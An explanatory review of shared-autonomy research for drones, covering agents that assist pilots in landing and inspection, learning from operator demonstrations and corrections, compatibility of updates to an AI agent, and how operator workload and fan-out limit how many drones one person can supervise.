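Here *c* is how readily the pilot follows the agent, and *s* is how well the pilot perceives depth. A pilot with *s* = 0 discovers mistakes only by yielding to the agent. Two more settings control how sharply the pilot moves the stick and how fast the pilot likes to fly. An agent trained with those two settings succeeded in 96.4 percent of 1,000 simulated landings, compared with 81.6 percent for an agent trained without them.

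Twenty-eight people each tried to land a real drone ten times alone and ten times with a learning agent, half of them starting with the agent. They stood 11 metres from the centre of a grid of nine platforms, each half a metre square, and 71 percent had no more than five hours' experience of flying drones. The agent had no information about the target or the platform layout. With its help, the success rate rose from 51.4 to 98.2 percent, and landings took about a third less time. No participant succeeded in more than 80 percent of landings alone or in fewer than 90 percent with the agent. Participants also rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with the agent.

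Backman and colleagues also rebuilt Reddy's method and compared it with their own in simulation. The average landing error was 0.08 metres with their agent and 0.33 metres with Reddy's, which learned nothing useful until they trained it in the test arena. The comparison somewhat favours their own agent, because they had to adapt a method designed for a game played with a few keys. It still suggests that Reddy's 2018 method does not easily transfer to places the agent has never seen.

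### Photographs and a green light

Participants in the landing study mostly liked how discreet the agent was, but 21 percent complained that they couldn't tell what it was trying to do. In *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023), the agent could therefore switch on red and green lights on the drone. The researchers programmed the simulated pilots to ease off the stick after seeing red for a while, and to descend or take the photograph after seeing green. They wrote no rules for when the agent should show the lights, and it learned to use them because they helped it finish the task.

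The missions were also harder. The pilot now controlled which way the drone faced, and had to photograph up to two platforms squarely, with all four corners in view, before landing on another. Twenty-nine people flew with the agent in three conditions: without lights, with lights, and with a headset that drew the drone's position and heading on the floor. Ten came back the following week to fly without the agent. Backman also flew 40 missions outdoors, 20 with the agent and 20 without it.

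| Success rate | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Landing indoors | 16.67% | 95.59% |
| Inspection indoors | 54.29% | 96.22% |
| Landing outdoors, one pilot | 45% | 80% |
| Inspection outdoors, one pilot | 62.5% | 85% |

Success was about equally high in all three assisted conditions. The lights cut inspection time by about 19 percent and distance flown by about 18 percent, but did not reliably shorten landing time. Pilots reported less mental demand and effort with the lights and ranked that condition first, although nobody had told them what the colours meant. Some pilots came to depend on the lights, hovering over a platform waiting for green when they would otherwise have landed.

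The indoor gains are large, but the comparison is weaker than in the landing study. All the unassisted flights came last and from ten people who chose to return. Their practice should have helped them, but half of them never landed successfully, so it is hard to doubt that the agent helped, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Many pilots also lost track of which way the drone was facing. The agent couldn't prevent this because it happened during the approach, before the pilot's steering had revealed a goal. An automatic safety system pushed the drone back into the arena 119 times during the assisted flights, compared with once in the earlier study. Success meant a correct landing or photograph, and the definition didn't mention staying inside the arena, so some successes may have come after the safety system intervened.

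The laboratory also made the agent's task easier, because motion-capture cameras gave the drone its position and the flying area was about six metres across. Outdoors, the drone had to estimate its own position, drifted and responded sluggishly, which probably explains the lower success rates. The only pilot in the outdoor trial had built the system.

### The wrong platform

The browser study gives the best evidence of what happens when the agent infers the wrong goal. Thirty-three people each tried to land on one of five platforms, 16 times alone and 16 times with the agent. With the agent, 93.8 percent of attempts ended in a safe landing but only 74.9 percent on the right platform, so almost one in five ended safely on the wrong one. Without the agent, pilots landed on the right platform in 26.4 percent of attempts and crashed in about 70 percent.

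Novices often aimed at the gap between two platforms because they misjudged the distance, and the agent then picked a platform for them. In 68 percent of the wrong landings the pilot was trying to descend in the last three seconds, and in another 21 percent the pilot was doing almost nothing. Either way, the agent received no sign that anything was wrong. Backman and colleagues argue that a pilot would rather land safely in the wrong place than crash, which is reasonable when the platforms are interchangeable, as they were in the experiment. On a real site, the wrong platform could be a neighbour's roof, and a photograph of the wrong insulator could go into the report unnoticed.

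Wrong goals were much rarer with the real drone, where only five of 280 assisted landings failed for any reason. By then the agent had a memory. The pilots' errors were also smaller relative to the distance between platforms, so their steering was probably a better guide to where they wanted to land.

Some methods infer the pilot's goal explicitly by assigning a probability to each candidate. Suppose two platforms are equally likely, and a push to the left has a probability of 0.8 if the pilot wants the left one and 0.3 if the pilot wants the right one. After one push, the probability of the left platform is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, and after two it is 0.88. Reddy and colleagues found that this kind of inference beat their standard method when the possible goals and the pilot's habits were known. The calculation treats each push as independent evidence. Random slips therefore tend to cancel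 out, but a pilot who misjudges distance makes the same error at every moment, so the probability of the wrong platform keeps rising as the pilot steers.

Recent work uses the agent's uncertainty to decide how much control it gets. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) measures this uncertainty as entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible goals. For the two platforms, entropy is 1 bit at the start and 0.54 bits after two pushes, and the machine's share of control grows as entropy falls. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) similarly gives a ground robot's user very little help until the robot nears an obstacle or a likely goal. Participants thought that amount of help suitable and called a competing method "too aggressive". Limiting the agent's control in this way protects the pilot while the agent is unsure, but not when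 it is confidently wrong. A robot arm built by J-Anne Yow and colleagues can ask the user a yes-or-no question to confirm the goal, which would catch that error, though it would interrupt the user.

### Diffusion and robot foundation models

How well an agent trained with simulated pilots works depends on how closely they resemble the pilot it later assists. Reddy and colleagues tested agents with simulated pilots other than those they had trained with. One simulated pilot steered towards the landing site but never used the main engine. It landed correctly in 46 percent of games with an agent trained alongside it, and in at most 10 percent with agents trained alongside other pilots or with no agent. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), on robot arms, still treats the choice of simulated pilot as a central difficulty, and builds one from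 a small amount of real operating data.

Diffusion models don't need a simulated pilot. A diffusion model learns what good examples look like by learning to remove random noise from them. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, trained one on expert flights towards many goals, so that it learned which actions an expert might take in each situation. The software adds noise to the pilot's command, in an amount set by a fraction γ between 0 and 1, and the model removes it, which moves the command towards something an expert might do. The command hardly changes when γ is near 0, but when γ is near 1 the noise wipes it out and the model generates an expert action regardless of the pilot's goal. In a simple steering test with a goal on each side and a pilot who always wanted the left one, moderate noise brought most runs to the left, while maximum noise split them evenly.

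Seventeen people played Lunar Lander and landed at the right site in 1.76 percent of games when playing alone and 32.35 percent with the diffusion model. They still crashed or flew out of bounds in 61 percent of the assisted games. These figures can't be compared with Reddy's because Reddy's lander had stronger legs. The method also needs expert examples that cover whatever the pilot may want to do, which are hard to provide for an unfamiliar site.

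This approach can override good commands, and it is slow. Later work addresses both weaknesses. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), the agent steps in only when its action is better than the pilot's for every possible goal. In Lunar Lander, this raised success from 93.3 percent under constant assistance to 100 percent with an expert simulated pilot, and from 75 to 83 percent with a pilot prone to random errors. *FlashBack* (2025) replaces the many small steps of noise removal with a faster model designed to stay closer to the user's input. Speed matters because the drone keeps moving while the software computes.

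These diffusion agents assist with simulated tasks and robot arms. *DiffusionCinema* (2026) uses diffusion to fly a camera drone, but it follows a written prompt and doesn't share the controls with a person. Ten people rated their workload at 21.6 when they used prompts and 58.1 when they flew the same shots by hand.

Large pretrained robot models are also changing what the agent can contribute. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Fourteen people tried it in simulation, and 13 of them also tried it on a real robot arm. They succeeded more often than the model did alone, and on the real arm more often than by manual control, while intervening less than half of the time. In *I See What You Want* (2026), software infers a person's mission from how they operate a robot, then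 gives the model a written description of it as an instruction when the person lets go. Control switches from person to agent, as in the 2018 drone experiment, but the agent no longer needs the landing pad's coordinates. If the method works for drones, a pilot might be able to read the inferred mission and correct it before the drone acts.

### Careless flying and lost skill

Help from an agent also changes how people fly. In the 2022 landing study, participants became less careful as they got used to the agent. They flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some described themselves as "reckless". Their average landing error with the agent grew from 8 centimetres in the earlier landings to 11 in the later ones, whereas without it they got better with practice. The failed landings with the agent are weaker evidence because there were only five. Four of them came in the last four of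 each person's ten assisted landings, which would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time.

Backman and colleagues suggest that people may have been testing the agent's limits, since a bad landing had no consequences for them. They also warn that long use could wear down manual skill, though their experiments were too short to show this, with a whole session lasting about an hour and a half. Losing that skill is clearly a danger in a case like the pothole flight, where the operator has to take over just when conditions get worse.

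Designers may be able to avoid this loss by using the same shared-control methods for teaching. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) proposes using them to find the parts of a task that a learner is most ready to practise. The agent in the 2023 drone study gave experienced pilots less help than novices, but only because the experienced pilots' commands needed less correction. The study didn't measure the novices' unassisted flying beforehand, so it is unknown whether they could fly any better without the agent afterwards.

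## Teaching the agent through demonstration and correction

In the landing experiments, the pilot's steering guided the drone during the flight but did not change the agent's weights. An operator can also change the agent itself, either by demonstrating the whole task or by overriding a trained agent when it errs. Researchers call the second method policy correction. Software records each situation and the operator's response. Operators can supply only a few hours of these recordings, so the training method must work with little data.

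### Copying the operator

The simplest method, imitation learning, trains the policy to repeat the operator's action in each recorded situation. But a skilled operator keeps the drone over the pad when landing, so the recording doesn't show what to do a metre to one side. If the policy makes a small mistake, the drone drifts to a place for which the policy has no examples, and it makes a bigger mistake there. Corrections help because they provide examples for the situations that the agent's own errors lead to, and the operator only has to show how to recover from those.

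Goecks, Gremillion and Lawhern (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, trained an agent to perch a simulated quadrotor using images from a downward-facing camera. The agent first copied demonstrations and then learned from the operator's interventions. With the same amount of operator input, it performed better than an agent trained only on demonstrations, and it needed on average 32 percent less data.

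An agent that learns only by copying a person can't get much better than that person. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes an agent that learned to land a simulated drone from 100 demonstrations, about 30 minutes of flying. It practised in the simulator and earned reward when a second network could not distinguish its landings from a person's. It had passed the demonstrators' average after 100 training rounds, and after 400 it levelled off at the upper end of their performance. To improve further, an agent needs a reward for the task itself.

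### A loss with two teachers

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined the two sources. Their agent, like the Lunar Lander agent in the previous section, estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Ordinary reward learning moves this estimate towards

*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

which is the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next situation, with γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count a little less.

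This goes wrong on a small set of demonstrations. The operator took one action in each situation, and the data contain nothing about the others, so the network's values for them are guesses. The maximum picks out the highest guess, and training spreads it back to earlier situations. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty for preferring actions that the demonstrator did not take:

*J*ᴇ = max [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *l*(*a*ᴇ, *a*)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᴇ)

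Here *a*ᴇ is the demonstrator's action, the maximum runs over all actions, and *l* is zero for the demonstrator's action and a fixed margin for any other. Suppose the operator turned left, the margin is 0.8, and the network gives left a value of 0.5 and right a value of 0.4. Left already has the higher value, but the penalty is still max(0.5, 0.4 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.7. Training widens the gap until left leads by 0.8 and the penalty is zero.

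The whole loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

*J* = *J*ᴅǫ + λ₁*J*ₙ + λ₂*J*ᴇ + λ₃*J*ʟ₂

*J*ᴅǫ is the error in the reward estimate over one step. *J*ₙ is the same error over ten steps, so a reward at the end of a flight reaches the early moves sooner. *J*ʟ₂ discourages large weights, so that the network doesn't just memorise a few demonstrations. The penalty *J*ᴇ applies only to the demonstrations. When the agent learns from its own attempts, λ₂ is zero and only the reward counts.

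Neither main part works alone. Without the penalty, guessed values dominate what the agent learns. With only the penalty, the values of successive situations don't fit together, and the agent has no sound basis for improving by trial and error. However, the penalty favors every recorded action, including the operator's mistakes.

In 42 Atari games, the combined method beat pure imitation on average score in 39 and beat the best human demonstration in 14. A strong agent trained without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to match the combined method.

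### Five drones and an intruder

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, used this loss to train agents that protect a simulated airport. Five defending drones start near a restricted zone, and one intruder starts about a kilometre away. The defenders succeed if any of them gets within ten metres of the intruder before it reaches the zone. The simulation is two-dimensional and all drones fly at up to 10 metres per second, so a defender cannot catch the intruder just by chasing it and has to anticipate its path. The radar misses the intruder 5 percent of the time.

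Each defender observes its horizontal distances, along two axes, to the intruder (if detected) and to the centre of the zone. It receives these four numbers for the latest three moments, twelve in total. It can't observe the other defenders. It has only two actions, turning one way or the other. The reward is +1 when a defender stops the intruder and −1 when the intruder gets in, with a small extra reward at each step for closing the distance.

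In the simple scenario, the intruder follows three fixed waypoints. In the complex one, it passes through a single waypoint whose position changes at random from flight to flight. People controlled the defenders by clicking on a map to place waypoints for each drone, and could pause the simulation. Software then translated the waypoints into turns the agent could have made.

The researchers compared four ways of training in the complex scenario. One agent learned only from its own attempts. The other three also learned from 500 recorded successes by people controlling all five drones, by an agent trained earlier, or by people correcting a trained agent. For these three, 30 percent of the examples in each training batch came from the recordings and the rest from the new agent's own experience. The researchers tested each agent on 30 flights after every 100 training flights, and they repeated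 each kind of training five times.

Drones following hand-written rules succeeded in 53 percent of complex trials, and people succeeded in 64 percent. The self-trained agent reached about 80 percent after 3,500 training flights, though the researchers also say it needed 5,000 or more to pass that level. The agent trained on corrections passed 80 percent after only 1,000 flights, so it learned three and a half to five times as fast, depending on which figure is used for the self-trained agent.

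In a master's thesis with the same title, Islam (2024) gives the final success rates:

| Training data | Success at the end of training | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Own attempts only | 74.2% | 9.8 |
| Plus 500 successes by people in full control | 83.8% | 2.2 |
| Plus 500 successes by a trained agent | 86.2% | 9.0 |
| Plus 500 successes by people correcting an agent | 95.3% | 3.5 |

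The 74.2 percent in the first row is doubtful. The thesis reports exactly the same figure for the simple scenario, although its text puts the self-trained agent at about 90 percent in that scenario and 80 percent in this one. The gain from corrections could therefore be about 21 points if the agent started at 74.2 percent or 15 if it started at 80, and the text gives it as 10.

### Do the corrections deserve the credit?

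The 2023 significance tests overstated the evidence. They used a statistic that counts the pairs in which a result from one group beats a result from the other. Five runs per group give only 25 pairs, but the paper lists values as high as 2,050.5, which suggests that the researchers treated many measurements of the same run as separate evidence. When Islam redid the tests with one value per run, full human demonstrations no longer gave significantly better final success than self-training (p = 0.67), though they still sped up learning. The advantage of corrections remained, with all five corrected runs finishing above all five self-trained runs and all five runs with full demonstrations.

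The count of 1,000 training flights, however, leaves out a large amount of earlier training. People can only correct an agent that already flies fairly well, so someone starting with nothing would have to train one first. The fairest comparison is with the third row of the table, since those recordings also came from a trained agent. The corrected runs won 23 of the 25 pairs in that comparison, so the operators did add something.

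It is less certain why corrections worked so well. Islam and colleagues credit variety, because the corrected flights passed through 2,761 more distinct positions than the flights under full control and 4,116 more than the trained agent's. That explanation is plausible and fits the argument about drifting copies, but no experiment tested the effect of variety alone. The corrected flights may also have been better flown, because each combined a competent agent with a person who stepped in, while 80 percent of the people in full control had no experience of controlling drones.

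Keeping only the successful flights also skews the recordings. People in full control failed on about a third of their flights, probably those with the hardest starting positions, so the recordings underrepresent the situations where an agent most needs teaching. Dropping the failures also hides how many flights people made. At a success rate of 64 percent, 500 successes take about 780 flights. The protocol asked eleven people for 30 to 40 flights each per round, or at most 440, so either some flew far more or the researchers counted demonstrations in some other way.

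People flew about one flight a minute, so 500 corrected flights took at least eight hours of their time. Simulated training flights cost very little by comparison, so saving 4,000 of them would not by itself justify the human time. Human correction makes more sense where practice flights are expensive, as with real drones, or where the higher final success rate matters.

### What the volunteers reported

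After each round, the volunteers filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. They rated correction as less demanding than full control on mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and they rated their own performance as better. Physical demand did not differ significantly, which isn't surprising for a task done with a mouse. A randomly drawn rating for full control is higher than one for correction in about 93 percent of pairs for mental demand, 88 percent for effort and 76 percent for time pressure.

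Some of that gap probably comes from the study's design. Everyone did full control first, so they had already practised the task and the controls for half an hour before they corrected the agent. Only eleven of the thirty people who agreed to take part finished. Those who found the work most tiring may well have been among the nineteen who left, and nobody knows how they would have rated either round. The researchers also used a test meant for two separate groups, although the same eleven people gave both sets of ratings. That mistake usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't count against the result.

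Even without these flaws, the comparison would have had a fairly predictable outcome. The volunteer placed waypoints for five drones in one round and a trained agent did most of the flying in the other, so the round with the agent should have taken less work. A comparison between correcting an agent and merely watching it would be more informative, since it would measure the effort of teaching.

Islam and colleagues conclude that people and agents working together outperform either alone, but their success rates don't support this for people and agents flying together. Agents flying alone after training on corrected flights succeeded 95 percent of the time, and people in full control succeeded 64 percent of the time. For the live team, the evidence on performance is the volunteers' ratings of themselves, which the researchers describe as performance that they "achieved". The experiment shows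 that operators can teach an agent something useful by correcting it, but not how often an operator and an agent succeed when they defend the airport together.

### How much advice, and from whom

By 2025 an overlapping team had moved to a similar task with more intruders. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a loss of the form

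β × (reward part) + (1 − β) × (imitation part)

With β = 1 the agent learns only from reward, and with β = 0 it only copies. Agents that drew on advice 10 percent of the time during training learned faster and performed better than agents with none. At 20 percent, agents did better still, and their results varied less from run to run. At 100 percent, agents did poorly in test situations that differed from training, because they had no chance to explore.

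In the 2023 study, changing the share of demonstrations in each batch from 30 to 50 or 70 percent made no significant difference, but raising the number of demonstrations from 2,500 to 5,000 and then 10,000 did help. This seems at odds with the previous result, but the two are compatible if the exact mixture matters little as long as the agent has enough examples and can still try things for itself.

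In the 2025 training, a hand-written algorithm and a trained agent gave the advice in place of people. The results therefore show how an agent responds to consistent advice, but a tired or distracted operator would be less consistent. One human expert took part in a later test, where two intruders acted as decoys for a third. The drones chased the decoys and failed, but succeeded with the expert's help. This is a single example without a success rate. The mistake probably came from a hand-written rule that sent each defender to the nearest intruder, not from the learned policy, which only flew it there. Correcting the flying would not have fixed that, so engineers need to know which part of the system makes the mistake before operators spend hours on corrections.

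### When both sides learn

The airport study ended once the operators had taught the agent, so none of the volunteers flew with the agent they had trained. In practice operators would, and they would also have learned something from the teaching, such as which approaches the agent handled badly before training.

Researchers use the terms co-learning and co-adaptation when both the human and the agent change. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed 77 reports and found that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. They cite a definition from Emma van Zoelen's research on human-robot teams that distinguishes them. In co-adaptation, partners adjust to the task and to each other, often without noticing. Co-learning alternates this stage with a second one, in which the partners keep what works by communicating about it. For example,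 co-adaptation may lead a drone operator to look twice at the agent's marks on rainy pictures. It becomes co-learning if the operator also tells the engineers, who retrain the agent on rainy pictures and report back.

More than half of the reports date from the two or three years before the review. Some studies have only a handful of participants, and the tasks include a robot waiter, a marble maze and carrying a table. In the table-carrying work, by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot estimates how willing its partner is to change. It keeps to the better way of turning the table if the partner is flexible, and otherwise follows the partner's way. There is little similar evidence for drone operators, partly because, as the first section noted, experimenters usually freeze the agent.

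### A better agent and a worse team

Retraining can make what the operator has learned about the agent out of date. Suppose the pothole agent judges 100 pictures and gets 90 right, and the ten it gets wrong were all taken in the rain. The operator has noticed this, and accepts the agent's answers in dry weather but checks them in the rain, judging nine of those ten pictures correctly. Together they get 90 + 9 = 99 right.

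Engineers now retrain the agent on the operator's corrections. The new version gets 94 right, including all ten rainy pictures, but it misjudges six dry ones with long shadows. The operator has no reason to change a habit that worked, and so accepts all the agent's dry-weather answers, 84 correct and six wrong, and gets nine right in the rain. The team's total is 93, six fewer than before, although the agent alone gets four more right. The team also gets one fewer right than the new agent would alone, because the operator wrongly overrules it on one rainy picture.

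In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of this risk, the compatibility of an update:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

In the example, the old version was right in 90 cases and the new one is right in 84 of those, so compatibility is 84/90, or about 0.93. This is the lowest value possible with these two accuracies, since the new agent makes only six errors and all six fall where the old one was right. A different new version could be right in all 90 of those cases and in four of the rainy ones. Its accuracy would also be 94, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two updates, but its compatibility would be 1. The team would stay at 99 from the first day, and the operator could gradually stop checking those four cases.

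The loss can be temporary. Once the operator has learned to check for long shadows and to trust the agent in the rain, the team can expect to get 94 + 0.9 × 6 = 99.4 right, slightly better than before the update. But the loss recurs with each incompatible update while the operator relearns, and an agent that retrains after every mission might never give the operator time to catch up.

How much an incompatible update hurts also depends on how the operator relied on the old agent. An operator who accepted everything gains from any increase in accuracy, and in the example would go from 90 to 94. One who checked everything loses no accuracy. The update harms the operator who had learned where the old agent failed and checked only those cases. The measure doesn't capture this, because it counts all 90 earlier successes equally, whether or not anyone relied on them. A value of 0.93 is also worse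 than it sounds when the 7 percent of earlier successes that the new agent gets wrong are the cases nobody checks.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining does not reliably produce compatible updates. In their experiment with people, a more accurate AI adviser could make the team worse. Their remedy is a further penalty in training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the cases that the old version got right)

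This penalty resembles the one Hester and colleagues used, with the earlier agent in place of the demonstrator. A larger λ preserves more of what the operator knows about the agent but may reduce accuracy. The tests of this method used decisions about single cases and involved no drones. A flight is harder to score because an early turn affects everything after it. Engineers could still start both versions of the agent from the same 100 positions in a simulator, compare the outcomes, and show the operator the newly failed cases before the next mission. If the new version failed in long shadows, for example, six photographs of those cases would be more useful than a compatibility score because the operator would know what to check.

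## Operator workload and the number of drones one person can supervise

The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how much attention each drone needs and on how well people work when they have too much or too little to do. For example, an operator takes a few seconds to recheck a photograph with a long shadow. This hardly matters with one drone, but with ten, the other nine go unwatched during each check, and the checks may add up to more time than the operator has.

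### Too much work and too little

An operator is overloaded when work arrives faster than they can deal with it. They then delay some tasks and drop others, often those that nobody will miss straight away, such as checking what an agent has marked. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) point out in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that performance also depends on whether the tasks compete for the same ability. Two camera feeds compete for the operator's eyes, so watching both is harder than watching one while listening to the radio.

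Underloaded operators, who have almost nothing to do, look at the screen less often, notice faults late, and then have to work out what has been happening before acting. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It may be why most of the unassisted pilots in NASA's wildfire simulation did not act on the failing battery, although a display that made the battery hard to see would have had the same effect.

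An operator can go from underload to overload within a minute. A good agent may leave its operator idle for twenty minutes until satellite positioning fails and every drone stops at once. The average workload for that flight would look moderate, even though the operator was always either idle or overloaded.

### Measuring workload

Most of the workload figures in the earlier sections come from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a high number means a poor performance. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The weight *w* of a scale is the number of times the operator picked it, from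 0 to 5, so the six weights add up to 15. With *r* for the ratings, the overall score is

workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Suppose an operator with four drones gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

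The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons to save time and report the plain average of the ratings, which here is 52. Two studies that both report a "NASA-TLX score" may therefore not be comparable.

The questionnaire's main weakness is that people fill it in afterwards, from memory. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that this makes it useless for software that has to react to workload during a mission. Researchers can instead ask for a quick rating during the flight, but the busiest moments are the worst times to ask. In the swarm exercise that Adams and colleagues studied, an experimenter collected ratings about every ten minutes. On one windy day, only one of the planned ratings fell in a period of high estimated workload, and nobody collected it because of a distraction.

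A secondary task measures the operator's spare capacity. For example, the operator presses a button whenever a light comes on while supervising the drones. Slow or missed presses suggest that the drones leave little spare capacity. This method gives a continuous record and doesn't depend on the operator's opinion, but the extra task adds to the load it is supposed to measure, and some operators neglect the drones to do well on it. It can also miss the kind of load that matters, since an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond quickly to a beep.

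Measuring workload from bodily signals avoids both the interruption and the extra task. Researchers have used heart rate, pupil width and electrical brain activity. Adams and colleagues used a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter to record heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and room noise. Neural networks turned these signals into separate estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening load. Software then combined the estimates, with an allowance for visual load, into an overall figure every five seconds. A figure of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

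The body also reacts to things other than work, however. Fifteen minutes before a demonstration for important visitors, one swarm commander rated their own stress at 7 out of 7. As the demonstration began, the estimate of physical load was 61, although the commander was moving far too little to explain it. In the first half hour, the commander rated their overall workload between 32 and 46, while the estimates for the same minutes ranged from 51 to 59. No independent measure of workload exists to show which was closer, so the best evidence available is agreement between several imperfect measures.

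### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle at an acceptable level of performance, can be calculated from two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention. Each drone therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and in each cycle it occupies the operator for IT. An operator with *N* drones runs out of time when

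*N* × IT = NT + IT

and dividing by IT gives

*N* = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is 90/15 + 1 = 7. After helping one drone, the operator has 90 seconds to help the other six before the first one needs attention again.

This assumes perfect timing. The operator is busy every second, and no two drones ever need help at once. In practice, a drone often waits for the operator to notice it, to finish with another drone, or to work out what has gone wrong. Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added this waiting time (WT) to the calculation in 2008:

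*N* = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting in each cycle, the formula gives 90/45 + 1 = 3 for the same drones. It counts all waiting as operator time, which is right while the operator is working out what went wrong, but not while a drone hovers in a queue as the operator helps another. Three is therefore a cautious estimate, and an operator who can accept idle drones can keep more in the air.

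Better autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time. If the drones in the first example could work alone for 180 seconds, one operator could handle 180/15 + 1 = 13 drones. But engineers tend to automate the easy interventions first, which leaves the operator with the hard ones. If those take 60 seconds each, fan-out is 180/60 + 1 = 4, fewer than the original seven, even though each drone needs help about half as often. Part of the longer interaction time comes from the autonomy, because an operator who has not looked at a drone for three minutes has to find out where it is and what it was doing.

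Learning agents also make neglect time harder to apply, because someone has to notice when it ends. A drone that loses its position stops and raises an alarm, but the pothole agent kept flying and marking in the rain, so its operator would have had to check it without being prompted. If such a check takes 10 seconds in every cycle, interaction time in the first example rises from 15 to 25 seconds and fan-out drops from seven to four. Without the checks, fan-out stays at seven but errors go unnoticed.

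### Fifteen drones over a model city

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied the fan-out calculation to building inspection, then tested pilots with fleets smaller and larger than the calculated number. Their system shows the operator a three-dimensional miniature of the site in a mixed-reality headset, with the drones moving around the buildings. The operator can leave a drone on autopilot, place new waypoints for it, or fly it by hand. The autopilot follows hand-written rules, not a learned policy.

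From preliminary trials in the simulator, the researchers estimated how often each drone would need the pilot and for how long. Relaunching a drone after charging took about 5 seconds and came up once in 526 seconds. Taking manual control, mostly after a loss of satellite positioning, took 38 seconds, and sending the drone to a different part of a building took 51. Each of these two came up about once in 1,050 seconds. Taken together, a drone needed attention every 263 seconds for an average of 24.81 seconds, so fan-out was 263/24.81 = 10.6. (The 263 seconds run from the start of one interaction to the start of the next and already include the interaction time, so there is no need to add one.)

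Automating the hard interventions would raise fan-out more than automating the frequent, easy ones. Relaunches made up half of all interventions but only a tenth of the pilot's work, so automating all of them would raise fan-out only from 10.6 to 11.8. Software that handled the loss of positioning by itself would remove just a quarter of the interventions but raise fan-out to about 17.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each flew three seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying order. The drones had to photograph 532 points on five buildings. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which building would be finished next and why particular drones had stopped. Pilots rated their workload from 1 to 10 on the Bedford scale by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about their spare capacity.

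| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points photographed per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is around ten drones, but their results suggest a lower one. Awareness of the drones' status (lost positioning, near collisions and low batteries) fell sharply by ten drones and barely fell further at fifteen. The fan-out calculation is consistent with this. Each drone should take up about 9.4 percent of the pilot's time, so ten would keep the pilot busy 94 percent of the time, leaving little time to look around, while five would take less than half. Fan-out gives the number of drones at which the operator runs out of time, but awareness can suffer well before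 that.

The drop in output at fifteen drones is weaker evidence of a human limit, because some of it would have happened with any pilot. At the per-drone rate achieved with ten drones, fifteen would have photographed 573 points, but the mission had only 532.

By the same calculation, fifteen drones need 141 percent of a pilot's time, but the pilots coped. Several said they stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and dealt only with problems the autopilot could not solve. This account is believable, because without the re-routing fifteen drones would take up about 69 percent of the pilot's time. Fan-out therefore depends on the standard of work. The fleet of fifteen covered the most ground, about 480 points against 380 with ten, but the pilot knew less about each drone. One licensed pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

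Six pilots are too few to establish how many drones one person can supervise, and their results varied a lot. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound. With real drones, video is delayed, links are unreliable and crashes are expensive, all of which make interactions longer or more frequent.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The exercise that Adams and colleagues studied seems to contradict these numbers. In November 2021, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme sent a swarm of flying drones and small ground vehicles into a mock town at Fort Campbell. One person at a time commanded the swarm through a virtual-reality headset from a nearby building, where they could not see the robots directly. On most of the main days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones, which the commander handled in the same way. On 16 November,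 one commander sent out 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

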